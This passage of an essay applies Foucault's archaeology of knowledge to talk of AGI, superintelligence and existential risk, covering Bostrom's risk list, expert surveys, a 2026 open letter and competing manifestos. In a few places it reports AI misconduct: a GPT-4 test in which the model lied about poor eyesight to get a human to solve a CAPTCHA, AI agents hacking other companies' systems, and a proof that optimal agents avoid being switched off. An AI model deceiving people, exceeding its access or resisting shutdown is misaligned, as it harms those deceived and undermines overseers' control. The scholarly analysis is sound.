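| Endurable | Theft of a car | Recession in one country | Thinning of the ozone layer |
| Terminal | Fatal car crash | Genocide | Existential risk |

The last cell holds risks whose worst outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom thought there had probably been no significant risk of this kind before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very rare asteroid or comet impact.

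The grid cut across the way specialists had already divided up disasters. Nuclear war belonged to military strategists and physicists, asteroids to astronomers, and epidemics to doctors. Bostrom divided each subject by whether humanity as a whole might not recover. An all-out war between the United States and Russia might be existential, but a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be. An asteroid would probably have to be more than a kilometre across, and more likely three to ten, to count as existential. He classed smallpox, the Black Death and both world wars as endurable, calling them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of the species. He then put the existential cases from every subject into one list.

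He ranked the sudden disasters roughly by how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, then nuclear war, then the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth, ahead of a genetically engineered virus and well ahead of asteroids. In his example, people tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

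Such a machine could stand next to the hydrogen bomb because a risk did not need a precedent to enter the list. It needed global scope, terminal intensity and some probability of happening, which Bostrom took to mean the best current subjective estimate. He knew that listing the simulation would strike some readers as frivolous, and replied that until someone refuted the argument for it, leaving it out would be "intellectually dishonest". An unrefuted argument could therefore justify listing a risk, as a crater does for asteroids. Because this standard admitted risks so easily, he needed a further judgement to limit the list, and he excluded supervolcanoes, supernovae and a gradual loss of human fertility as too unlikely.

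Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. That may help to explain why tiny self-copying robots headed his list of risks. He warned, as Gubrud had in 1997, that nanotechnology could make an arms race unstable. Gubrud's paper is closer to this argument than to the later one about AGI. Bostrom thanked Gubrud, Hanson and the philosopher John Leslie, whose book *The End of the World* had surveyed the threats to human survival in 1996. No profession yet had authority on the subject, and Bostrom wrote that scholars had published more on the habits of the dung fly than on existential risks.

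The word "potential" in Bostrom's definition brings in a second grid, which concerns what humanity might become. Besides sudden extinction, he included outcomes in which people survive but never develop into "posthumanity", or do so only in a narrow or worthless way. One of these is "technological arrest", in which the necessary technology might prove too difficult. On a strict reading, a peaceful and prosperous humanity that stayed as it is for a million years would have suffered an existential disaster. Someone who does not hope for a posthuman future has no reason to class that outcome with extinction, so this half of the definition depends on a particular view of what people are for.

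In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue that Bostrom set the bar for an existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", and so put historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom did insist that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible. But he also proposed that people who act out of concern for humanity as a whole should give priority to avoiding existential disaster. The objection has force because, under that rule, where the bar is set affects where attention and money go.

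### Two histories of extinction

Historians have described the longer past of the idea in two ways. Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), places the turning point in the Enlightenment. Many earlier thinkers assumed that everything possible must exist at some time or place. On that view, other planets had rational inhabitants, so reason would survive the loss of humanity. Moynihan argues that this confidence gave way as astronomers failed to find these inhabitants, geologists learned that species vanish, and philosophers came to think that values depend on beings who uphold them. He distinguishes extinction from the religious apocalypse, in which the end of the world completes a moral order. Because extinction would complete no such order, people who understand it have a reason to protect their future.

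Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation* (2023), dates the decisive break to the 1850s. In Torres's account, Christian beliefs about the immortal soul and the end of time had made human extinction nearly unthinkable for most people in the West. Those beliefs weakened in the nineteenth century, just as physicists concluded from the second law of thermodynamics that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. Torres then follows a series of "existential moods", each of which began with a new way everyone might die. Nuclear weapons made the danger immediate after 1945. From 1980 onwards, evidence that an impact had killed the dinosaurs made nature look less safe. Around 2000, Bostrom and others began to warn that future technologies would be more dangerous than anything before.

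Moynihan and Torres disagree about the date and about what changed. Moynihan thinks people mainly came to understand what extinction would mean. Torres thinks they lost a faith that had ruled it out and discovered its possible causes one by one. Moynihan treats the discovery as a step towards maturity that should lead people to want to secure a long future. Torres separates the harm of dying out from the supposed harm of there being no more people afterwards, and distrusts those who give most weight to the second. Torres's dates fit Bostrom's list better, since nearly everything on it depends on science from after 1945. Moynihan's account better explains why Mary Shelley had already written *The Last Man*, a novel about the last human being, by 1826.

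Foucault would have objected to "discovered" in Moynihan's title, because it suggests that extinction was already there for people to notice. Torres's account is less open to this objection, but its causes of death are also things that scientists found. The objection is weaker here than it was for madness. Species do die out, as Cuvier showed in the 1790s when he identified certain fossil bones as those of elephants that no longer existed. A historian can reasonably write about how people learned that their own species could die out too. But neither Shelley nor the physicists of the 1850s had a category in which war, disease and machines were ranked by probability and prioritized for prevention. Bostrom formed that object in 2002, long after people began to fear extinction.

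### How the two objects came together

Giving a machine the wrong instructions is an old problem in programming, called a bug. In Bostrom's example, a bug destroys humanity. To take this example seriously, people have to connect several things that computer scientists had kept apart.

One connection is between intelligence and power. Bostrom assumed that the machine's "enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power" to annihilate us. Vinge argued for the connection with the example of a prisoner who talks his way out. Someone who thinks power depends mostly on money, armies and the consent of other people will not easily accept it, and will see a superintelligence with the wrong goals as a nuisance. But anyone who accepts it can take a machine defined by its place on a scale of abilities and put it in the terminal row of Bostrom's grid.

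AI was also linked to dangers that governments already recognised. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give priority to reducing the danger that AI will wipe out humanity, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement left out simulations and nanotechnology and kept the two items on Bostrom's list that already had treaties, agencies and budgets. It did not mention superintelligence or AGI, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The comparison was about priority, but it also suggested what sort of response from officials would be fitting.

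Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their signatures depended on a relation between building a system and testifying to its danger. In this discourse, a person's standing to warn comes partly from having built the technology, whereas we don't expect the director of a chemical company to certify that its products could end the world. Critics suspected that the warnings were also advertisements, since a product that could threaten humanity must be powerful. That suspicion makes sense only because of the relation between building and warning.

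Bostrom also argued that superintelligence could reduce existential risk. He recommended getting it early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period between the invention of destructive nanotechnology and a defence against it. The same paper thus listed superintelligence among the things that might kill us and retained Good's idea that it could save us.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres offer a different explanation. Their 2024 article, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises, traces the pursuit of AGI and the fear of extinction to the same small circle of people and donors, and further back to eugenics. Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and also backed DeepMind. Foucault would have called part of this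 account doxology, since it concerns who held which opinions and what they stood to gain.

This evidence explains well why these particular people took up both subjects and could afford to continue. It explains less well why outsiders later found the connection convincing. Hinton, for example, had spent most of his career on neural networks without belonging to their circle, and he signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk after seeing what the new systems could do. Still, donors paid for many of the institutes and conferences that made the connection respectable, and Foucault's method gives no way to tell how much that mattered.

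### Estimates without cases

Expert probability estimates turn an argument about an unbuilt machine into a number that people can compare with the numbers for other hazards. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent, and he called this a subjective opinion. Later estimates looked more like measurements because researchers collected them from many people and reported averages.

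The best-known example is a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane cite its finding that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The range reflects different wordings of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5 per cent, but it was 10 per cent when they asked other respondents how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had no settled estimate and formed one from the wording of the question.

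The number also depends on who counts as an expert. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent. People with an outstanding record of forecasting other events put it at about 0.4 per cent. The gap hardly closed, even though the two groups argued with each other for months and the organisers offered rewards for persuasive reasoning. Both groups had some claim to authority, the specialists because they knew more about AI and the forecasters because they had a record of accurate predictions, though on questions that resolve within a few months or years.

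Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about thirty of the hundred days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. There is no series of cases, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to record it. Bostrom added that the past offers less reassurance than it seems to. Even if early catastrophes struck nearly all planets with life, any observers would find themselves on one of the lucky ones, so our survival so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

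People who discuss such an event have to find substitutes for the missing case. The oldest are analogies, such as Vinge's rabbits and dogs, and others are smaller incidents. Bostrom cited Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed them all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and the signatories of the White House accord promised controls against such hacking. One can treat these incidents as small versions of losing control to a superintelligence, rather than as ordinary security failures, only if one accepts the connection between present systems and future ones. The incidents cannot establish that connection by themselves. Bostrom also included "something unforeseen" in each of his categories, to cover dangers that nobody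 has described.

Superintelligence and existential catastrophe lack instances in different ways. If someone built a superintelligence, people might be able to observe it and argue about whether it met Bostrom's definition, but extinction would leave no one to observe it. An existential *risk*, however, can already have instances, because Bostrom defined risk by what people know. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because on the knowledge available at the time there was some chance of disaster.

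A statement about existential risk therefore presupposes a domain of evidence and reasonable belief as well as a domain of future events. A statement about the Mountains of Kong was different, because Binger could test it by going to look. Someone who says in 2026 that AI carries a 5 per cent risk of extinction does not have to retract the estimate if humanity is still here in 2100, just as the physicists of 1945 were not foolish to worry. A critic has to show that the evidence available now does not support that figure.

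## Do these objects belong to one discourse, and is it a science?

AGI, superintelligence and existential risk have separate histories, but by 2026 many of the same people were talking about all three. For Foucault, that would not be enough to make them objects of one discourse. Their speakers would also have to draw on related concepts, and common rules would have to govern which positions they can take and how they can disagree. An open letter of July 2026 is a good place to look for this, because it is short, more than a thousand people signed it and dozens of them added comments.

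Employees of companies that build the most advanced AI systems signed Pacing the Frontier (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also says that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

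The words "AGI", "superintelligence" and "existential risk" appear nowhere in the statement, but anyone who knows Good's argument about machines that design better machines will recognise it there. Some signatories used these or related terms in their comments. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote of catastrophic harms from AGI, and Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of an "intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic used the word "existential", but about the liberties of the free world and general prosperity rather than human extinction. Foucault's warning against identifying a discourse by its vocabulary applies here.

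### Who may speak, and from where

Talking about AI requires no licence, unlike practising medicine. The signatories got their standing from their jobs, and the website lists them with their employers and usually their job titles. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Dawn Song, whom the website lists as a vice-president at Meta, is also a Berkeley professor who has studied computer security for years. A professorship usually qualifies someone to speak on a scientific question, but here Song's standing came from the job at Meta.

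Song wrote as an observer, citing her own tests of whether AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Others offered their surprise as evidence. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that after a decade in the field she still finds progress faster than she predicted, and Rahtz, who has evaluated AI for three years, called the recent pace a shock. In most fields, experts lose authority when their predictions keep failing. Here the failures support the claim that progress is faster than expected, and they count as stronger evidence when the expert has more experience.

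The signatories warned of systems beyond "our ability to understand or control". "Our" can refer to the engineers or to humanity, and an outsider could speak only for humanity. The signatories commented in a personal capacity, which was easier for some than for others. Dario Amodei, for example, signed as an employee of Anthropic, although he is its chief executive. Anthropic welcomed the petition, saying it was "glad to see broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

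Two weeks earlier, a group with a different status had spoken. According to *We Must Act Now* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates warned that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. A Nobel prize in economics qualifies someone to discuss jobs and growth, but it doesn't tell them what is happening inside a laboratory. Open letters had become an ordinary way to join the argument that summer. Willison (2026) describes another, on models that anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it and responded three days later with its own position.

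Evaluators often speak from a site that the laboratory controls. Companies publish *system cards*, reports on what a new model can do and what testers found wrong with it. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 (2023) included tests by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center. In one, the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. The group could observe this only because OpenAI gave it access, whereas nineteenth-century hospital doctors did not depend on a maker for access to their patients.

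At a hearing, politicians decide the questions. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, the AI critic Gary Marcus was a witness at the same session, so senators could put the same question to both. On internet forums such as LessWrong, by contrast, writers can use pseudonyms, and their reputation depends on how other users receive their arguments.

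People who leave a laboratory have a further kind of standing, because they have worked inside it and no longer depend on it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies not to punish staff who warn the public about risks. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, at the risk of losing valuable shares. The following year he led the writing of *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story about a fictional AI company. He had thus spoken as an employee, a former employee and a forecaster, and people had different reasons to listen to him in each role.

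Foucault thought that the variety of such positions, rather than any single mind behind them, characterises a discourse. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) provides some evidence for this, though its aim was to find what Pérez-Urbina calls the *Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The study examined 14 texts written between 2017 and 2025 by seven AI executives and investors, two by each. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences that express or contradict the doctrine, along with the writers' responses to worries about AI, and counted the codes per 1,000 words, giving some double weight. A text's *adherence* is its score for the doctrine minus its score against. Its *balance* is the smaller score divided by the total. A text with 10 points for and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third.

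The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but scores varied widely. Ten of the 14 texts combined the promise of a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. The most common response to a worry was to acknowledge it, often before praising technology further. Pérez-Urbina also found that stances grew further apart after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, while support for the doctrine generally increased.

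Amodei wrote both the text that leaned most heavily against the doctrine, in 2023, and one of the hopeful but qualified ones, in 2024. He may have changed his mind, but the occasions were also different. The 2023 text is about his company's safety policy and came from a government summit on AI safety, where talk of risk is expected. The 2024 text is an essay on how AI could improve the world.

### What the concepts bring with them

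The letter's request to "buy time" depends on a group of concepts that people in the field use together. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which may be fast or slow, and an intelligence explosion would be the fastest kind. *Alignment* is the work of making a system pursue the goals people want it to. Timelines and takeoff determine how long people have to finish that work. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually over a century can care about alignment without seeing any reason to buy time.

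The field of concomitance, a discourse's borrowings from other subjects, here includes nuclear physics. Gao writes that AI's ability to create better AI reaches a critical point "just like a runaway nuclear chain reaction". In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each one splits 1.1 others on average, a hundred rounds multiply the number of splitting atoms about 14,000 times, whereas at 0.9 the reaction dies out. The analogy therefore implies a sharp threshold. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 could measure how close they were to that threshold, because the neutron count rose as they added layers of uranium and graphite. But the letter's signatories say only that it is hard to predict how much automated research would speed up AI progress.

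Nuclear strategists also worried about arms races, and game theorists gave them a way to describe one. The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game that two mathematicians devised in 1950 at RAND, which then worked largely for the US Air Force. Suppose two laboratories each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each gains 1 rather than 3.

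John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because he hoped the letter would establish *common knowledge* of the possible need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows of the need, knows that the others know, and so on. Common knowledge makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, since racing is still the better choice. It helps in a different game, where racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because even the winner might lose control of the machine. Each laboratory then prefers to slow down if the other does, and mainly needs to be sure that the other will. Schulman also wanted laboratories to begin designing such mechanisms voluntarily, which is sensible in this second game but naive in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

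Gao's statement that nobody is willing to stop alone is true in both games, so the conclusion depends on which concept is borrowed. A prisoner's dilemma calls for an enforcer or repeated dealings in which each side can punish the other, while the second game may need only credible assurances. The letter's signatories could leave that choice open because they asked for tools without saying how anyone would use them.

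*Alignment* has more than one source. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Later researchers added the idea, from economics and decision theory, that preferences can be written down and maximised. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object that the word suggests lining up two well-defined things, when people's stated wishes can differ from their interests and different people's preferences conflict. They also consider "misalignment" a euphemism when a biased system causes someone to lose a job.

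Science fiction has been used both to develop ideas about advanced AI and to discredit them. Vinge thought its writers had met a real problem early, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote their forecast as a story so that readers could follow it month by month. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development, used science fiction to discredit cautious views. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), comparing AI manifestos in *The Stories We Govern By*, find that he associates such views with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Both sides rely on readers knowing the same stories, which is some evidence of a shared field, though the stories are also widely known outside it.

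### Accelerate, pause or dismiss

The most ambitious archaeological claim about AI talk would be that the same rules produce the competing positions of people who want to speed up development, people who want to pause it and people who call it hype. Their disagreement would then be what Foucault calls a point of diffraction, like the dispute between Physiocrats and utilitarians over value.

Oldenburg and Papyshev come closest to supporting it. They compared one manifesto from each side on its vision of the future, its social values, the role of science and technology, and how much human beings can still affect. For pausing, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. For acceleration, they chose Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and for the critics, the research philosophy of Timnit Gebru's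 Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

The manifestos differ on who should act. MIRI wants an international "off switch", Andreessen wants markets free of regulation, and DAIR wants the communities that AI harms to share in deciding what to build, or whether to build it. But Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three depend on a "critical juncture logic". Each manifesto presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its radical remedy. Without that remedy, MIRI expects catastrophe, Andreessen stagnation and DAIR deeper inequality.

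This common ground is real but too general to serve as a rule of formation, because nearly every warning has the form "Things will go badly unless you do what I propose." DAIR's claim that AI will reproduce inequality unless people resist is conditional, so it seems odd to call it determinism. Three texts, one for each camp, are also a small sample.

The case is better for the first two camps, because they share several premises. Both treat intelligence as something that people can increase by technical means, and both expect AI to speed up the research that improves AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that MIRI fears this recursive self-improvement while Andreessen celebrates it. Both camps also treat the pace of development as the issue to argue about. From there they go in opposite directions, as Foucault requires. One develops concepts such as verification, containment and the off switch,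 and the other develops an account of builders, abundance and the harm done by delay.

This choice of pace also appears in public argument outside the manifestos. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and nearly 1.4 million Twitter posts from verified accounts. Their software mapped words so that those used in similar ways were close together, then looked for clusters to treat as topics. They used early versions of these topics in 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023; 13 people took part both times. They found three main debates. One was whether AI comes from rules that experts write or from ability that emerges with more computing power. Another was whether a system is a tool or something like a mind. The third was about the morality of using AI, especially whether to slow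 its development down or speed it up.

The July letter skilfully avoided that last choice. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, admires three decisions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter uses "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", asks for preparation rather than immediate action, and does not spell out the existential threats. Someone who wants full speed today could therefore sign it. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned approach was better than panic in a crisis. His signature suggests that the disagreement is partly about timing, and that accelerating and pausing exclude each other only at a given moment. Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, said that month that companies "may have to pace" development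 after OpenAI's agents had hacked into other companies.

The people who speak of hype hold two views. Some accept that AGI is a sensible goal but think present systems are further from it than their makers claim. Marcus is one of them, since he answered Huang's announcement by asking for evidence and definitions. If a critic calls language models "spicy autocorrect", a benchmark or a new mathematical proof can count against that claim. These sceptics use the same rules as the enthusiasts but reach a different verdict.

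Other critics reject the question. The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow and colleagues describe how some researchers replied that the signatories gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms that the industry was already causing. Whereas the utilitarians had answered the Physiocrats' account of value with another account of value, these critics raised a different topic instead of debating the length of the pause.

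The rules behind their subject also look different. Their objects are harms from systems already in use, such as a biased decision about a job or a loan. DAIR treats the people affected as able to say what the harm is, and insists on paying them and involving them in the research. The grid consists of social groups and their unequal power, and includes no scale of intelligence. A historian who called all this a third option within the discourse on AGI would be accepting that AGI is the natural centre of any discussion of AI, which these critics deny.

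Some evidence counts against a clean separation. Bristow and colleagues regard "Ethics" and "Alignment" as caricatures of two camps, and say that people in both worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, support many of the same policies, and fear that design flaws will become harder to reverse. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that the British government's AI Security Institute works on catastrophic risks as well as misuse and bias. So institutions can connect the two sets of concerns, and if evaluators began to score a biased loan decision and a loss of control on one scale, a common discursive formation might appear.

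For now, a better comparison from Foucault is psychiatry and organic medicine, neighbouring discourses that limit each other. On the evidence so far, people who want to accelerate AI, people who want to pause it and people who doubt its progress share one discursive formation. Researchers who start from present harms seem to belong to a neighbouring one, though a fuller study of how the two groups respond to each other could change that.

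### Why the recent studies are not archaeologies

None of the three studies set out to do an archaeology in Foucault's sense. Oldenburg and Papyshev study *sociotechnical imaginaries*, visions of a desirable future that a group holds and institutions support. They take the three camps as given and describe what each hopes for and fears. An archaeologist might start with the same camps but would have to ask whether they are units at all.

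Pérez-Urbina uses critical discourse analysis, which relates wording to power and ideology. He finds signs of a doctrine in what executives write and attributes changes to political and social events. Foucault would have classed most of this with doxology, the history of opinions and interests. He refused to treat a theory as "the hypocritical translation of an interest". This refusal is a drawback, because readers reasonably want to know who profits from a prediction.

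Anthis and colleagues ask how people make sense of AI through *frames*, schemas that organise experience. This separates AI from the people who interpret it, a separation Foucault tried to get away from in his chapter on objects. Their software also groups texts by which words occur together. It could detect that "AGI" and "profit" often do so, but it could not establish whether a contract and a benchmark report that both say "AGI" are about the same object.

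Their work is still useful to an archaeologist, because Foucault needed a large stock of statements before he could look for regularities, and nobody can read 371,312 newspaper articles. Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, does use Foucault's concept of discursive formations, but applies it to the language models themselves. He argues that a model trained on billions of documents has learned how people speak from various social positions, and proposes calling it a "large discourse model". His theory is about the models and does not explain how people came to speak of AGI.

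### "TESCREAL" as an object

The method should also work on the terms critics use. Gebru and Torres group seven movements under the label "TESCREAL": transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, members of these movements want to enhance human beings, expect a technological singularity, hope to spread intelligence through space, try to reason better or do good more efficiently, and give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements overlap and that their ideas drive the race to build AGI.

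People who studied the present harms of AI were the first to notice the bundle. They saw money, students and government attention going to the risk of extinction, and wanted to know why. Gebru had authority as a computer scientist who had worked on ethics at Google until the company forced her out in 2020. Torres had authority as someone who had once written sympathetically about existential risk and then left. The seven movements form one grid, and descent forms another, since Gebru and Torres place each movement in a line that they trace back to eugenics.

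Talking about TESCREAL means connecting things that people usually discuss separately, such as who gave money to an institute, what a philosopher wrote about the far future and what an AI company wants to build. Before someone connected them, a critic could attack longtermism or OpenAI but had no single thing to blame for both. Foucault thought discourses form objects by making such connections. TESCREAL is still not a fiction, because the movements exist and some people have belonged to several of them.

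Whether the bundle is one thing remains open. Bristow and colleagues report the objection that the label conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of its advocates' other opinions. Foucault would also have considered shared descent weak evidence of unity, since tradition and influence were among the first notions he suspended. Getting their ideas from the same mailing list in the 1990s does not guarantee that two people now speak by the same rules, and people can share rules without having heard of each other.

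The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Gebru and Torres attribute the connection between the two men to common origins, but their shared premises would be enough to make them rivals within one discursive formation. As Hacking would have expected, some of the people classified this way have responded to the label. Andreessen, for example, described himself on social media as a "TESCREAList".

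### Two kinds of knowledge

Foucault distinguished two French words for knowledge. He used *connaissance* for what a person or a discipline knows, such as the fact that syphilis causes general paralysis. He used *savoir* for the objects, positions, concepts and uses that a discursive practice forms, which people draw on to make statements that turn out true or false. Homicidal monomania belonged to the savoir of psychiatry, since doctors could diagnose it, dispute it and testify about it, but it was never connaissance, because the illness as Esquirol described it did not exist. There is already a great deal of savoir about AGI, even if nobody knows what AGI is.

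Foucault found savoir in fiction, regulations and political decisions as well as in science. His territory of natural history includes Benoît de Maillet's *Telliamed*, an eighteenth-century dialogue in which a fictional sage explains that land animals came from the sea. By the same reasoning, the savoir of AI can include Vinge's essay, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and the July letter.

Foucault distinguished four thresholds that a discourse may cross on its way to becoming a science. It may cross only some of them, or several at once, and he denied that they were natural stages of growth. He thought only mathematics had crossed all four at once. The placings in the last two columns are judgements, explained below.

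| Threshold | A discourse crosses it when | Talk of AGI | Talk of existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | One system for forming statements is at work | Crossed by the early 2020s | Crossed some time after 2002 |
| Epistemologization | Some of its statements claim norms of proof and coherence and dominate the rest | Crossed among researchers | Crossed in part |
| Scientificity | Its statements also obey formal rules of construction | Only in narrower claims | Only for some hazards |
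| Formalization | It can define its own axioms and build on them | An isolated formula | Isolated theorems |

Talk of AGI crossed the threshold of positivity once people began to link tests of human beings with tests of machines, and laboratories with outside judges. Talk of existential risk had not yet crossed it in 2002, when Bostrom defined the term, because a single paper was not enough to establish a practice. Institutes founded at Oxford in 2005 and Cambridge in 2012 gave the subject regular authors and readers who could correct one another.

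For epistemologization, Foucault required a group of statements to claim to meet norms of verification and coherence, "even unsuccessfully", and to serve as a model or check for the rest. Benchmark reports do this for AGI. Huang could announce AGI without one, but Marcus could then criticize him for that. Benchmarks have less influence outside research. The American government, for example, renamed the whole field without consulting one. Probability estimates serve a similar function for existential risk, but people can check them only for coherence with one another, because there are no outcomes to compare them with.

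Neither discourse as a whole has crossed the threshold of scientificity. The statement that a model solved a given percentage of games with given software is scientific, because its terms and procedure are fixed and others can repeat the test. "This system is AGI" is not yet a scientific statement, because two competent people can reach opposite verdicts from the same scores without either making a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord's table of existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020) includes both kinds of statement. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million for asteroids and comets, and one in ten for AI that does not share our values. Astronomers can support the first figure with evidence from craters and telescope surveys, but the second is Ord's own judgement. He warned that his estimates were rough, but listing them in one table makes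 them look like the same kind of estimate.

Foucault did not think that falling below this threshold made a discourse wrong. He called clinical medicine "certainly not a science" but thought it had established definite relations with physiology, chemistry and microbiology. Similarly, a warning about AI can be right and rely on sound experiments without belonging to a science of existential risk.

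The threshold of formalization is the most surprising, because part of the discourse on AGI seems to have reached it without the rest. Legg and Hutter's definition of 2007 is a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, for example a game that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays between 0 and 1, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's intelligence.

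Mathematicians can prove things about this quantity, such as that no program can calculate K in every case, so researchers can only approximate an agent's score. K also depends on the choice of programming language, and the formula ranks agents without marking a point at which an agent becomes AGI. Foucault noticed that a formalized science can restate its past in its present terms, as mathematicians treat the Greek method of exhaustion as a naive form of integral calculus. But nobody can derive the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, or OpenAI's "economically valuable work", from Legg and Hutter's formula, so the formula is a formal part of a discourse that does not depend on it.

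The discourse on existential risk has similar parts. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open, for instance by not letting anyone switch it off. The proof concerns agents that pursue a stated goal perfectly. Applying it to a language model requires experiments showing that training produces something close enough to such an agent.

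## What does the analysis leave open about the things themselves?

A history of what people wrote cannot show whether training can produce an agent of the kind Turner and colleagues described, because that is a question about machines. Foucault left such questions to what he called the history of the referent. Three of them matter for AGI, superintelligence and existential risk: whether anything meets a given definition, whether a given prediction is true, and how probable a given harm is. People easily answer one and think they have answered another. If Huang was right that AGI has arrived, for example, we still would not know how likely AI is to kill everyone. A system could also do great harm without meeting any definition of AGI.

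### A specification, a comparison and a possible future

Engineers are trying to build AGI to a specification. Once the specification is fixed, what people say about AGI makes no difference to whether a system meets it, just as what people say about bridges makes no difference to whether a bridge can carry the load in its contract. But testers have to make a vague specification more exact before they can use it, and two careful testers may do this differently. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, refers to "most economically valuable work", so a tester has to decide whether "most" refers to kinds of task or to the wages people earn for them, and whether physical work counts.

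General paralysis was different, because doctors could find its cause and learn that they had misunderstood the disease. No such discovery can show that a specification is mistaken, though it may be useless or badly worded. Some people would object that general intelligence is a real property that definitions of AGI try to capture. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and some psychologists infer that a common factor lies behind the results. If machines had such a factor, researchers might discover that a definition had missed it. GPT-5's profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, gives little sign of one.

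Predictions about AGI also depend on people's decisions. A forecaster has to guess whether companies will go on spending and whether governments will stop them, whereas an astronomer can predict an eclipse without considering anyone's choices.

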